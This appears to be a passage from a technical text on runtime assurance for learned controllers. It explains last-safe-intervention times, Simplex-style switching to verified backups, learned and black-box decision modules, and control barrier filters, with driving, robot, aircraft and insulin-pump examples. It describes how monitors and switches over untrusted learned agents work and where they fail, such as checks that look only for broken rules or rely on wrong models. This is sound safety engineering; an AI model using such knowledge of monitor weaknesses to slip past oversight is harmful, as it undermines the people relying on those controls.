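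RSS calculates the safe distance for a given response time. Solving the same equation for the response time at a given distance gives the last safe intervention time. For a stationary obstacle 60 metres away and the dry-road figures above, this is 1.17 seconds, as in the table. With the same figures, a response time of 0.4 seconds gives a safe distance of about 36 metres.

The formula also covers the case that time to collision misses. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second. The rear car takes 0.4 seconds to respond and may accelerate at 3 metres per second squared during that time. It then brakes at 6 metres per second squared or more, while the front car brakes at no more than 8. The rear car must stay about 21 metres behind. If it takes a full second to respond, the distance rises to about 41 metres.

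The result depends heavily on B, and the rear car cannot measure how hard the car in front can brake. If the front car brakes harder than B, the proof fails and the cars may collide. Setting B to infinity would remove this risk, but the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as stationary. In the example it would need a gap of about 46 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would prevent normal traffic flow. They propose that regulators set the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads.

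### Following the agent's own plan

The alternative is to use the agent's planned actions. In the Safety Shell, the driving system introduced earlier, several driving programs each produce a planned trajectory and a *world model*, a representation of the surroundings that includes predicted movements. Hanselaar and colleagues compute the last safe intervention time for each plan in steps of a tenth of a second.

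They begin with the risk at each future step τ:

R(τ) = Σ P(E, τ) · S(E, τ)

The sum runs over adverse events E, such as a collision or a loss of control. P is the estimated probability of the event during that step, and S is its severity. In their simulations, a risk of 0.25 or more counts as unreasonable. The computation then goes as follows:

1. Find the first step at which the planned trajectory carries unreasonable risk. If there is none, the last safe intervention time is infinite.
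2. For each earlier step θ, construct a combined trajectory that follows the plan until θ and then performs the escape manoeuvre, which is emergency braking along the same path.
3. Recompute the risk of the combined trajectory over the full prediction period.
4. Take the largest θ for which the risk stays below the threshold at every step, according to every world model.

The third step is necessary because braking changes where the car will be when other vehicles arrive. A stop that avoids a pedestrian may leave the car in the path of a van, and a calculation based only on the pedestrian would classify that stop as safe. Requiring every world model to agree makes the result cautious, because an object that only one program detects is enough to shorten the window, whether the object is real or a sensor error.

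For the dry-road example with constant speed, this method should give roughly the same 1.75 seconds, rounded to a step and adjusted for the risk threshold. Its advantage is in more complicated traffic, where the plan includes turns and other vehicles are moving. The result depends on how accurately the plan describes what the agent will do. If a learned agent changes its plan between two calculations, the last safe moment may arrive sooner than predicted. The threshold is also a matter of judgement, and Hanselaar and colleagues say it approximates the experimenter's own sense of unreasonable risk.

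A backup may not work throughout a long window. For example, a car approaching a junction might stop before it if it brakes now, in front of crossing traffic if it brakes in one second, and on the far side if it brakes in two. The largest safe delay θ is then at least two seconds, but for part of that time the car has no usable backup. If the car needs one at every moment, the monitor should test increasing values of θ and stop at the first that fails.

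### One escape manoeuvre or all of them

A car that can no longer brake in time may still be able to steer around the obstacle. Driving researchers therefore calculate a *time to brake*, a *time to steer* and, for accelerating out of danger, a *time to kickdown*. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of such measures, groups them under *time to manoeuvre*, the latest moment at which a given manoeuvre still avoids the collision. This is the last safe intervention time when the only rule is to avoid a collision. The *time to react* is the longest of these times across a set of manoeuvres.

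Söntges and colleagues define time to react over every trajectory the car could physically follow, which is more than any computer can test. Testing only some of them gives a time that is safe but may be too short, because an untested trajectory might allow a later escape. Their method instead computes an upper limit on the time to react by finding a moment after which no escape is possible.

They start with a point on the planned trajectory and compute a region that contains every position and velocity the car could reach from there, removing the states that collide with something. If the region is empty by the end of a three-second prediction, there is no escape from that point. The car model is deliberately simple, a disc that can accelerate in any direction up to a limit, so that its region contains everything a real car could do. The search for the moment when escape becomes impossible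 can repeatedly halve the interval, because once no escape exists, none will appear later on the same trajectory. (The junction example doesn't contradict this. A car that is free to choose any manoeuvre can always carry on for another second and brake then.)

In one test, a car travelling at 20 metres per second on a two-lane road approached a stationary obstacle in its lane. The method showed that no escape existed after 0.79 seconds. A separate trajectory planner, using the same car model, found an escape that started at 0.72 seconds, so the true limit for this model lies between the two times.

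The figure a designer should use depends on its purpose. Söntges and colleagues consider systems that reduce the severity of a crash and should leave the driver in control as long as any escape remains, so they want the upper bound. A runtime envelope has to take over while an escape certainly exists, so it needs the lower bound, 0.72 seconds, minus any delays. It also needs a backup that can perform the escape manoeuvre, and a simplified car model does not establish that a real car could.

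### How uncertainty shortens the window

The examples so far assume that the gap, the speed and the braking are known exactly. Suppose that in the dry-road case the sensors may overstate the gap by 2 metres and understate the speed by half a metre per second, and that worn brakes may deliver 7 metres per second squared instead of 8. If these three small errors occur together, the last safe intervention time falls from 1.75 seconds to about 1.36, and time-to-act falls from 1.35 seconds to about 0.96.

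A monitor can allow for such errors by tracking a set of possible states instead of a single estimate. *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues, 2026) uses *zonotopes*, symmetrical shapes that a computer can store as a centre and a list of directions. New measurements lengthen the list, so the monitor must occasionally replace the shape with a simpler one that contains it. As long as the sensor errors stay within their stated limits, the monitor never misses a real violation. But the simpler shape includes states that the system could not be in, so some alarms are false.

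Their monitor has four methods for simplifying the shape. It chooses one by predicting how tight each would leave the shape after the next few measurements, and a small neural network can learn to make this choice faster. All four methods produce a shape that contains the original, so a bad choice by the network can make the shape larger than necessary but cannot break the guarantee. In tests with a simulated robot arm that had to stay out of a forbidden region, changing methods during the run gave significantly fewer false alarms than using one method throughout. The monitor reports whether a rule may be broken now, not how much time is left to act, but an oversized shape also affects time-to-act calculations. A larger set of possible states contains some that are closer to the obstacle, and a monitor has to calculate the time from the closest one.

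Uncertainty about other road users grows quickly with time. If a car travelling at 30 metres per second may brake at 8 metres per second squared, it could be 4 metres short of where constant speed would have taken it after one second, and 36 metres short after three. Some road users may also be out of sight. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) assumes that an obstacle may be hiding at each critical edge of the sensors' field of view, and gives that obstacle a range of possible positions and speeds.

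Several actors can also call for opposite responses, as when a driver needs to brake for the car in front while another car approaches fast from behind. RSS avoids the conflict by making the rear car of each pair responsible for the gap. The vehicle can then compute the acceleration limit that each nearby car imposes and obey the strictest. As a result, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim only to ensure that a vehicle never causes an accident, and they accept that another driver may still hit it.

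### Worst-case and probabilistic versions

A worst-case calculation requires the backup to succeed for every state and every movement within stated limits. Althoff and Dolan, in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, run this kind of calculation while the vehicle is driving. They predict every area that the vehicle and the other traffic could occupy, allowing for sensor noise, disturbances and a partly unknown starting state.

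The limits must rule out some behaviour by others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car surrounded by others on a motorway. If those cars might do anything, no action can guarantee its safety, so no value of θ qualifies, not even zero. Designers therefore often assume that other drivers obey traffic rules. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) points out that this assumption weakens the guarantee from avoiding collisions to not being at fault in them.

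*Comprehensive Reactive Safety* also argues that avoiding every place another vehicle could reach is needlessly conservative, because the car will see what the vehicle does and can respond. But a car that loses its sensors after making a plan has to follow a path that is safe whatever the other vehicles do. Likewise, a backup that brakes blindly has to be safe from the start against every movement within the limits, while one that keeps observing can wait for new information.

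A probabilistic version accepts a small chance of failure, ε:

θ_ε = max { θ ≥ 0 : the probability that the system breaks no rule is at least 1 − ε }

*Prediction-Based Reachability Analysis for Collision Risk Assessment on Highways*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, provides the kind of prediction needed to compute the time left to act. The method attaches probabilities to the states a vehicle could reach, and uses a model that predicts several possible accelerations and the probability of each.

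The choice of ε can matter more than the quality of the prediction. In the braking example, suppose the agent holds its speed and the monitor assigns a 3 percent probability to a wet road. If ε is 5 percent, the monitor can ignore that possibility, and the window is 1.75 seconds. If ε is 1 percent, the window is 0.5 seconds, the same as in the worst case. If the monitor uses the longer window and the road is wet, the car hits the obstacle at about 14 metres per second.

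The Safety Shell weights each probability by severity to deal with this, but the weights are fairly mild, running from 1 to 2 for collisions. If a single collision is the only possible event, the threshold of 0.25 permits an estimated probability of just under 25 percent for the mildest collision and just under 12.5 percent for the worst. Hanselaar and colleagues derive these probabilities from measures such as time to collision and describe the result as a relative risk, so they are not forecasts of how often cars will crash. But because the threshold permits some estimated risk of collision, the last safe intervention time doesn't carry a worst-case guarantee, even though every world model has to agree.

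Both versions depend on assumptions, so the computed window is wrong if actual conditions exceed the worst-case limits or if the probabilities are inaccurate. For rare events, inaccurate probabilities are harder to detect than exceeded limits, because the monitor may have little or no data from which to estimate them.

### From time left to risk tiers

A designer can turn the time left into tiers by choosing thresholds. In simulations by Hanselaar and colleagues, a plan is sufficiently safe if its last safe intervention time is at least 1.9 seconds, and immediately dangerous if that time is 0.4 seconds or less. Between these thresholds, the system considers another driving program. At or below 0.4 seconds, it may have to make the emergency manoeuvre. The lower threshold has to cover the actuation delay, because their last safe intervention time doesn't subtract it. In the braking example,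 where the delays also total 0.4 seconds, the lower threshold is the same as a time-to-act of zero.

At constant speed on the dry road, the car 60 metres from the obstacle is therefore already in the middle tier, and it enters the lowest tier 1.35 seconds later. On the wet road, it reaches the lowest tier in a tenth of a second.

The upper threshold is meant to leave room for a comfortable response. Hanselaar and colleagues suggest at least 1.5 seconds, or alternatively a limit on the braking required, such as 25 percent of the car's capacity. For a car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared and is approaching a stationary obstacle, the 1.5-second and 25 percent thresholds are equivalent at 8 metres per second. At 20 metres per second, the same car with 1.5 seconds left must use about 45 percent of its braking capacity to stop smoothly. A designer who wants the same comfort at every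 speed should therefore set the threshold in terms of braking, or increase the time with speed.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without driver input, defines a collision risk as "imminent" when braking at less than 5 metres per second squared can't avoid the collision. The system's emergency manoeuvre is for this situation. For a car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared, the imminent tier begins 0.75 seconds before the last moment when braking can prevent the collision at 20 metres per second, and about 1.35 seconds before it at 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation covers. On a wet road where the car can manage only 4, braking can no longer prevent the collision by the time the tier begins.

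The time left to act can be measured in steps instead of seconds. *MobileGrail* (2026), which guards agents that operate phone apps, counts the steps from when there is enough evidence to justify blocking an action to when the action would do harm.

Tiers also need to separate "act now" from "too late". The Safety Shell sets the time left to zero both when the escape manoeuvre works only if it starts immediately and when it no longer works. This causes little trouble there because the system brakes in either case, but a design that responds differently once a collision is certain, for example by tightening the seat belts, needs to distinguish the two cases. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* assigns minus infinity when the manoeuvre cannot avoid a collision, and mentions that the scale could extend to finite negative values, which would let a monitor record how late it was.

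## Switching control to a backup

An estimate of the time left is useful only if some mechanism acts on it. The classic mechanism is the *Simplex architecture*, a design by Sha and colleagues in which a decision module can switch control from an unverified controller to a verified backup. Researchers have since adapted it for learned agents, groups of vehicles and unverified backups.

### One cycle of the Simplex architecture

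At every control step, often many times a second, the learned agent proposes an action. If that action could take the system out of the recoverable set before the next step, the decision module discards it and switches control to the backup. Otherwise, the action goes through. This test is called the *forward switching condition*. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes several ways to build it. If the model of the system has no uncertainty, the decision module can simulate the proposed action for one step. If the model has uncertainty, the module can compute every state the system could reach in one step and check that all of them are recoverable. It can also switch whenever the system is too close to the edge of the recoverable set, whatever the agent proposes.

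When the decision module skips the prediction, its margin has to cover the greatest change possible in one step. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, express this with a function h that is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge. The backup takes over when

h(x) < λ(x), where λ(x) = η · maxₐ(−ḣ(x, a))

Here η is the length of a control step and ḣ(x, a) is the rate at which h changes under action a. The condition therefore shrinks the recoverable set by the most h could fall in one step.

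For the car that can brake at 1 metre per second squared, h = 2d − v². Suppose it approaches the wall at 3 metres per second, the agent can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, and a step lasts a tenth of a second. At that speed, the recoverable set ends 4.5 metres from the wall. One step of full acceleration would move the car about 0.3 metres closer and add about 0.3 metres to its stopping distance, so the backup must take over at about 5.1 metres. The formula gives a slightly smaller margin in h than the car needs (1.2 instead of 1.22), because it uses the rate at the start of the step, and h falls faster as the car speeds up. A designer should use the fastest rate over the whole step or add a little to the margin.

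This check is stricter than simulating the action. If the agent proposed holding its speed five metres from the wall, the car would still be recoverable one step later, but the backup would take over anyway. In practice, backups can still spend little time in control. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues simulated a flock of 15 robots, each with its own backup and decision module, and the backups were in control 2.47 percent of the time on average. The robots' ordinary steering rules alone had repeatedly brought them too close together, which never happened with the backups in place.

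In the original Simplex design, once the decision module rejects an action, the backup takes control and keeps it until a person re-enables the agent.

### Why checking for broken rules fails

Switching to the backup only when the agent is predicted to take the system out of the allowable set does not guarantee safety, as *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows with a three-state machine. The method is tempting because it requires only the safety rules, not a recoverable set.

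Suppose a machine has three states, called home, corridor and crash. The backup keeps the machine at home, but the untrusted controller moves it from home into the corridor. From the corridor, both controllers lead to the crash. A decision module that checks only whether the next state breaks a rule lets the machine enter the corridor, and neither controller can then prevent the crash. Predicting further ahead doesn't solve this in general, because the corridor can be longer than any fixed number of predicted steps.

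The same thing can happen to the car in the dry-road example, which needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. A one-second prediction at constant speed shows a collision only when the obstacle is 20 metres away, which is too late to stop. The prediction must cover at least 1.25 seconds at this speed, and 2.5 seconds at twice the speed. A designer who works out these times has in effect computed the edge of the recoverable set.

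Switching at the edge of the recoverable set is safe, but it can block actions that would also have been safe. Miller and colleagues change one detail of their machine so that the untrusted controller returns it from the corridor to home. The backup would still crash the machine if it took over in the corridor, so the corridor is outside the recoverable set and the decision module always keeps the machine out. Yet the untrusted controller could have moved the machine between home and the corridor indefinitely without a crash.

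However, using this opportunity means relying on the untrusted controller to behave as expected, because only that controller can prevent the crash while the machine is in the corridor. The analysis assumes that the controller's effect in each state is fixed, but a learned agent may behave differently after retraining or when it receives unfamiliar input. A designer who wants protection against anything the agent might do therefore has to give up some safe opportunities.

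### Learning when to switch

Miller and colleagues define an optimal switch as one that never lets the system become unsafe and otherwise collects as much reward as possible, such as one point for every step under the untrusted controller. They train a neural network to make this choice by trial and error, with a penalty for reaching an unsafe state:

p = −r_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ))

Here r_max is the largest reward for one step, n is the number of states, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Suppose the system is deterministic and the switch depends only on the current state. If the system ever becomes unsafe, it does so within n steps, because after that it only repeats states it has already visited. Even after n steps of discounting, the penalty outweighs all the reward the system could collect. So if the best switch has a total reward of zero or more,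 it is safe.

The experiments used the length of a training run in place of n. With runs of 400 steps and a discount factor of 0.995, the penalty is about 1,485 points, while an endless run under the untrusted controller earns at most 200. With this substitution, the argument covers only violations within a single run. The proof applies to the best possible switch, which training may not find, so Miller and colleagues tested the networks during training and chose the best performer among those that stayed safe.

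A simulation of vehicles following a leader compared the learned switch with one that computes all the states the system could reach. The table shows how often the untrusted controller was in control, averaged over 100 runs with random starting conditions.

| Scenario | Learned switch | Switch using reachable states |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 65.3% | 19.5% |
| Vehicle moving in a plane | 56.6% | 7.4% |
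| Vehicle in a plane, with an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% |
| Aircraft in three dimensions | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| Four followers and an obstacle | 46.8% | 53.8% |

Neither switch broke a safety rule in these runs, although 100 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 percent. The learned switch gave the untrusted controller more time in three scenarios and less in two. Miller and colleagues conclude that in those two, training had found a safe policy but not the best one. With four followers, the learned switch took about 6 milliseconds to decide, compared with 876 for the other method.

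The comparison is not entirely fair to the older approach. Outside the cruise control scenario, the reachability method checked only for broken rules, because the recoverable set was too hard to compute. It also broke the safety rule in a separate cruise control run that did use a recoverable set. Miller and colleagues use the corridor example to explain such failures, but that example doesn't apply to a switch based on a recoverable set. That run may instead have started outside the set.

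A learned switch also puts a neural network inside the decision module, the component on which the safety of the whole arrangement depends.

### Checking the backup's plan during operation

The original Simplex design needs a proof that the backup works from every state in the recoverable set. Engineers may be unable to prove this for a backup that is itself a neural network or a complicated optimiser. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking each of the backup's plans just before the system relies on it:

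1. The agent proposes a command.
2. The backup builds a plan that starts with this command and then brings the system to safety.
3. The decision module predicts what the whole plan would do. It accepts the plan only if it is *permanently safe*, which means that the system breaks no rule during the plan or afterwards, when the last command repeats forever.
4. An accepted plan replaces the one in storage. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the stored plan remains.
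5. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan and keeps the rest for the next step.

The system carries out the agent's command if the decision module accepts the new plan, and otherwise continues with the last plan the module accepted. That plan was safe from the previous state, so the rest of it is safe from the present one. By induction, the system stays safe whatever the agent and the backup do, provided that it starts with a safe plan and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one.

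A decision module that rejected every plan would also satisfy this theorem, so a second theorem covers usefulness. The agent keeps control throughout if each of its commands leaves at least one safe plan available, the backup always finds such a plan, and the decision module accepts every safe plan.

Miller and colleagues classify Black-Box Simplex as safe only if all allowable states are recoverable. The requirement of permanent safety seems to answer this objection, because a plan ending in the corridor would fail the check.

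The design depends on finding plans with a safe ending, such as a stop or a clear holding circle. In a simulation of robots crossing a circle to reach the opposite side, a safe ending could be the robots moving at constant speed along paths that never cross. The researchers stopped the optimisers in both the primary and backup controllers early so that they would make mistakes. With seven robots, the backup proposed a plan at step 11 in which two robots' paths would later cross. The decision module rejected it, and the stored plan took all seven robots to safety. With twelve robots, the decision module rejected ten plans. Every robot reached its target, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the minimum of 1.7.

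The F-16 study used neural networks as the backup. These networks are a compressed version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers had analysed ACAS Xu mostly for encounters between two aircraft. Mehmood and colleagues simulated larger groups flying across a circle at 807 feet per second, with an autopilot steering each aircraft straight towards the opposite side.

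With three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other under the networks alone; less than 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. Black-Box Simplex, with a required minimum separation of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With fifteen aircraft, two collided under the networks alone, while under Black-Box Simplex the closest pair stayed 1,500.5 feet apart. The aircraft moved in something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed. In a four-aircraft case where both methods were safe, Black-Box Simplex interfered less with the aircraft's direct routes, keeping them 1,600 feet apart where the networks kept them 5,342 feet apart.

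A half-foot margin was enough because the decision module predicted the flights with the same model the simulator used, and the simulation had no wind or sensor errors. In a real formation, the module would have to check sets of possible states, and the fifteen aircraft together have 240 state variables. Such checks took only about 2 milliseconds for the seven robots, which together have 28 state variables.

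Computing time could also be a problem. The software predicted each aircraft's flight about 55 times faster than real time and had to choose new commands every two seconds. In that time, it could predict nearly two minutes of flight for one aircraft, but only about seven seconds each for fifteen aircraft handled one after another. Running out of time for checks would not make the aircraft unsafe, but they would keep following old plans instead of making progress.

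### Returning control and retraining the agent

If the backup keeps control permanently, the agent may never complete its mission. Phan and colleagues therefore add a *reverse switching condition*, which determines when the agent gets control back, and retrain the agent while the backup has control. Their design still needs a verified backup and assumes both controllers can observe the full state.

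The method was tested on a simulated rover that drives towards a target among obstacles. The backup brakes to a stop, turns towards a clear direction and drives on. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the rover needs at least 0.41 metres of clear space. Of this, 0.2 metres is for braking, 0.2 metres is a required safety distance, and 0.01 metres allows for parts of an obstacle that the sensors could miss. The agent gets control back only when there are 0.81 metres of clear space. The rover takes five control steps to cover the extra 0.4 metres at top speed, so the agent cannot immediately trigger the backup again.

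While the backup drives, the agent keeps proposing actions, but the rover does not carry them out. A simulation predicts where each action would have led, and the training method gives unrecoverable actions a large penalty. Over 10,000 runs from random starting points, the backup took over in 456 and was in control for about 71,000 steps, each of which produced one training update.

The researchers then tested the agent without a backup, from the same 1,000 starting points before and after retraining. The number of runs with an unrecoverable action fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. The 71,000 retraining updates, which included the situations where the agent had gone wrong, helped more than 3 million more samples of the original training. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the test does not measure how well the improvement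 carries over to new surroundings.

An agent trained behind a safety mechanism may be unable to operate without it if the training data leaves out the agent's rejected actions. In an experiment on balancing a pendulum, Phan and colleagues trained some agents with a mechanism that replaced every unrecoverable action with a recoverable one and used only the replacement as training data. Without that protection, these agents proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, after about 15 steps on average. Agents whose training data included the unrecoverable actions, with penalties, did so in none.

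Another test used a simulation of an artificial pancreas, a device that gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The backup can only switch off the pump, because nothing in the system can remove insulin the patient has already received. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs, but the network was retrained during those runs and did not need the backup in the remaining 9,600. The guarantee covers only dangerously low blood sugar, since switching off the pump cannot stop blood sugar from rising too high.

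### Choosing among several backups

A single backup is a compromise, because a controller that can recover from many states may recover slowly. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, use two backups for a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path. One is designed for a speed of 1 metre per second and the other for 1.5. Software calculates in advance which combinations of sideways and heading error each backup can correct, for different ranges of path curvature. During the drive, the decision module needs to account for only the curves just ahead, so the recoverable set is larger than if it had to account for every possible curve.

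The agent's action goes through if at least one backup could recover from the predicted state, and the decision module records which backup would recover fastest. If no backup could recover, the last one recorded takes over. During a recovery, a faster backup can replace a slower one as soon as the state is inside the faster backup's recoverable set. The agent gets control back once the robot is close enough to the path and heading the right way.

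The researchers tested this by reversing the primary controller's steering. In 1,000 simulated runs with an idealised model of the robot, the decision module kept the robot within the limit by predicting one step, or 0.05 seconds, ahead. When a backup took over, the robot was on average 0.44 metres from the path with both backups available, 0.41 metres with the slower one alone and 0.39 metres with the faster one alone. The second backup therefore gave the primary controller a little more freedom.

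On the real robot, predicting one step ahead was far from enough. The table shows the largest distance from the path, in metres, on circular tracks with three curvatures.

| Prediction length | Slower backup | Faster backup | Both backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 11.44 | 9.46 | 10.82 |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 1.69 | 2.31 | 1.96 |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.11 |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

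The model used to compute the recoverable sets leaves out wheel slip, the delay before the motors respond and limits on acceleration. Predicting further ahead compensates for these omissions by making the backup take over earlier, but the researchers had to find out how far ahead to predict by experiment. The mathematical guarantee for the idealised robot therefore doesn't apply to the real one.

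At ten steps, each backup kept the robot within the limit on its own, but the robot exceeded the limit when both were used. Jäger and colleagues found that these violations occurred when control passed directly to the faster backup. A second backup enlarges the recoverable set only if the robot can recover from the added states.

They also tested the design with a neural network that had learned to drive by imitating a person. In three runs on an urban test track with a 12-step prediction, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. The network needed only one brief intervention per run on average, not counting those at the start and end. These results are encouraging but cover very little driving. The decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, well within the 50-millisecond control step.

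### A graded switch among driving systems

The Safety Shell chooses among several driving programs. Its arbiter, the decision module of this design, gives each program a preference score based on its design and recent performance. It then applies three rules:

1. If another program has a safe plan and a higher preference score, the arbiter switches to it, provided that enough time has passed since the last switch.
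2. If the current plan leads towards danger, the arbiter switches to a program that has a safe plan and a high enough preference score.
3. If the current plan is immediately dangerous and no other program qualifies, the arbiter starts the emergency manoeuvre.

Hanselaar and colleagues apply these rules with the thresholds described earlier: a last safe intervention time of 1.9 seconds for a safe plan and 0.4 seconds for an immediately dangerous one. Between these thresholds, a program qualifies under rule 2 once the time left on the current plan has fallen to that program's preference score. The better alternatives therefore qualify first, and less attractive ones qualify only as the danger gets closer.

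Suppose one alternative program has a score of 1.5 and would continue the journey, while another has a score of 0.8 and would pull over. The current program has not detected a pedestrian, and its plan has 1.7 seconds left. Neither alternative qualifies yet, so the current program has a chance to detect the pedestrian and correct its plan. At 1.5 seconds, the arbiter can switch to the program that continues the journey, if that program's own plan is safe. Otherwise, at 0.8 seconds, it can switch to the one that pulls over. If neither has a safe plan by 0.4 seconds, the car makes the emergency manoeuvre.

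This approach makes false alarms less disruptive. If one program detects an obstacle that isn't there, another program may be able to change lanes where a simple backup would brake hard. But when programs produce conflicting descriptions of the surroundings, the arbiter cannot determine which one is right, and it cannot detect a danger that they all miss. Hanselaar and colleagues therefore want the programs to differ in how they perceive the road and how they plan.

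In a comparison on selected simulated cases, the Safety Shell was at least as safe as the alternative designs and kept automated driving available more of the time.

### Preventing rapid switching

If the same boundary governs switching in both directions, control can pass back and forth at almost every step. The agent pushes the system to the boundary, the backup pulls it back slightly, and the agent pushes it there again. In a car, this is uncomfortable for passengers and makes the car less predictable to other road users. In a simulated electricity network, Mehmood and colleagues' distributed design kept the voltage within its limits, but switching between the controllers made the voltage jump.

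The usual remedy is to make the condition for returning control to the agent stricter than the condition for removing it. The distributed design returns control only when h is greater than mλ, where m is more than 1, so that the agent can keep control for at least m steps. With m set to 5 and the car approaching the wall at 3 metres per second, the backup would take over at about 5.1 metres from the wall, and the agent would need 7.5 metres to regain control at the same speed. Phan and colleagues also use a less cautious method, which simulates the agent for several steps and returns control if the agent would not trigger the backup during those steps. This works less well if the agent's behaviour is hard to predict.

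A designer can also set a *minimum dwell time*, the shortest time a controller must stay in charge. This minimum must never delay a switch that safety requires. The Safety Shell applies its waiting time only to switches under rule 1, which improve comfort or progress, so danger can still trigger a switch at once. A delay before the agent regains control is less of a concern, because a working backup can keep the system safe for as long as necessary.

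When there are several backups, dwell times also give each one enough time to reduce the error before the next switch. Without that time, switching can make the system unstable even if each backup is stable on its own. Jäger and colleagues avoid endless switching by allowing changes only towards faster backups during a recovery. They return control to the agent when a Lyapunov function falls below a threshold, instead of after a fixed time. In simulation, making that threshold stricter had no consistent effect, so the extra margin may be unnecessary for their robot.

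### A faulty backup or decision module

The original Simplex design protects against a faulty agent, but a faulty backup can still cause an accident. Adding more backups does not remove this risk, because the decision module relies on whichever one it selects. Black-Box Simplex can tolerate a faulty backup, because an unsafe plan from the backup fails the check and the system still has a stored plan.

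However, the stored plan is a fixed list of commands, so it cannot correct for disturbances. In the seven-robot simulation, a small uncertainty about speed made the range of possible positions grow throughout the plan. The decision module can allow for this when it checks the plan, but it will then reject more plans. Either controller might also crash or get stuck in a loop. Mehmood and colleagues suggest setting a time limit and running the components on separate hardware, so that a crash in one does not disable the others.

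None of these designs can guarantee safety if the decision module accepts an unsafe action or plan. A module with correct software can still do so if its model is wrong. When Jäger and colleagues' robot strayed more than 11 metres from its path, the decision module was applying its rules to a prediction that did not match how the robot moved.

Aviation has a standard for this arrangement, ASTM F3269. Its 2021 edition covers aircraft systems that use runtime assurance to bound the behaviour of complex functions. Developers surround a function they cannot fully verify with a monitor, a switch and recovery functions that they can verify. A learned agent fits the role of the complex function. A learned switch like that of Miller and colleagues fits less easily, because it makes one of the trusted parts as difficult to verify as the agent.

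## Correcting actions instead of switching

A safety filter can look for the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed, instead of taking full command from the agent. Hobbs and colleagues note that the second edition of the ASTM standard allows for such designs, which they call *active set invariance filters*.

### The barrier condition

The filter uses the function h from earlier sections, which is zero or more inside the recoverable set. A switch only has to check whether h is about to become negative, but a filter also limits how fast h may fall:

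ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes when the system takes action u in state x, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition lets h fall quickly far inside the set, only slowly near the edge, and not at all at the edge, so a system that starts inside the set and obeys the condition never leaves. If every state has at least one available action that satisfies the condition, h is a *control barrier function*.

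At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_agent‖² over the available actions u, subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

If the agent's proposal u_agent already meets the condition, the solution is the proposal itself. For many machines, the command enters the equations of motion linearly, so the problem is a *quadratic program*, which standard software can solve whenever a solution exists.

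Some safety rules can't be used directly as h. Suppose the agent controls a cart's acceleration and the designer sets h equal to the distance from a wall. The rate at which that distance changes depends on the cart's current speed, which a new acceleration doesn't immediately change, so the condition contains nothing the filter can adjust. Researchers have extended the method to such cases, but the designer can also avoid the problem by including speed in h.

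### A cart in front of a wall

Suppose the cart is d metres from the wall, approaches it at v metres per second, and can accelerate or brake at up to 1 metre per second squared. As for the car in earlier sections, h = 2d − v². If u is the acceleration towards the wall, then ḣ = −2v(1 + u). With α(h) = kh, where k is a number the designer chooses, the condition becomes

u ≤ kh/(2v) − 1

At 8 metres from the wall and 3 metres per second, h is 7. With k = 1, the cart may accelerate at no more than about 0.17. If the agent requests full acceleration, the filter reduces it to 0.17, but it leaves a request to brake unchanged. At the same distance and 4 metres per second, h is zero and the filter allows only full braking. Full braking always satisfies the condition because it keeps h constant, so the filter always has at least one allowed action.

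Hobbs and colleagues simulate a cart that starts at rest 1.75 metres from the wall, with a primary controller that always commands full acceleration. The table shows when each mechanism would first intervene if it could act at any instant.

| Mechanism | Time of first intervention | Distance from the wall | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch at h = 0 | 1.32 s | 0.88 m | Full braking |
| Filter, k = 10 | 1.23 s | 1.00 m | Slightly less acceleration |
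| Filter, k = 5 | 1.14 s | 1.10 m | Slightly less acceleration |
| Filter, k = 1 | 0.66 s | 1.53 m | Slightly less acceleration |

The filter intervenes earlier in every case, but more gently. With k = 1, it takes almost half a second to reduce the acceleration to zero, and the cart reaches a top speed of about 0.8 metres per second before it slows and creeps towards the wall. With the switch, the cart reaches 1.3 metres per second and then brakes as hard as it can. Hobbs and colleagues also found the filters slightly more cautious than the switches in their simulation.

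A larger k delays the intervention and makes it more abrupt. The time between filter runs limits how large k can be. If the filter runs ten times a second, a k above 10 would let h fall below zero before the filter runs again.

Engineers call these filters *minimally invasive*, but the filter makes the smallest change that meets the barrier condition, which is stricter than safety requires. At 8 metres and 3 metres per second, for example, the cart could safely accelerate at full power for a moment longer. The filter also minimises the change at each step separately, so several small corrections may alter a journey more than one late intervention would.

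This version of the filter needs no backup controller in principle. But a disturbance could push the system outside the set, where the problem may have no solution, so Hobbs and colleagues say a backup should still be present.

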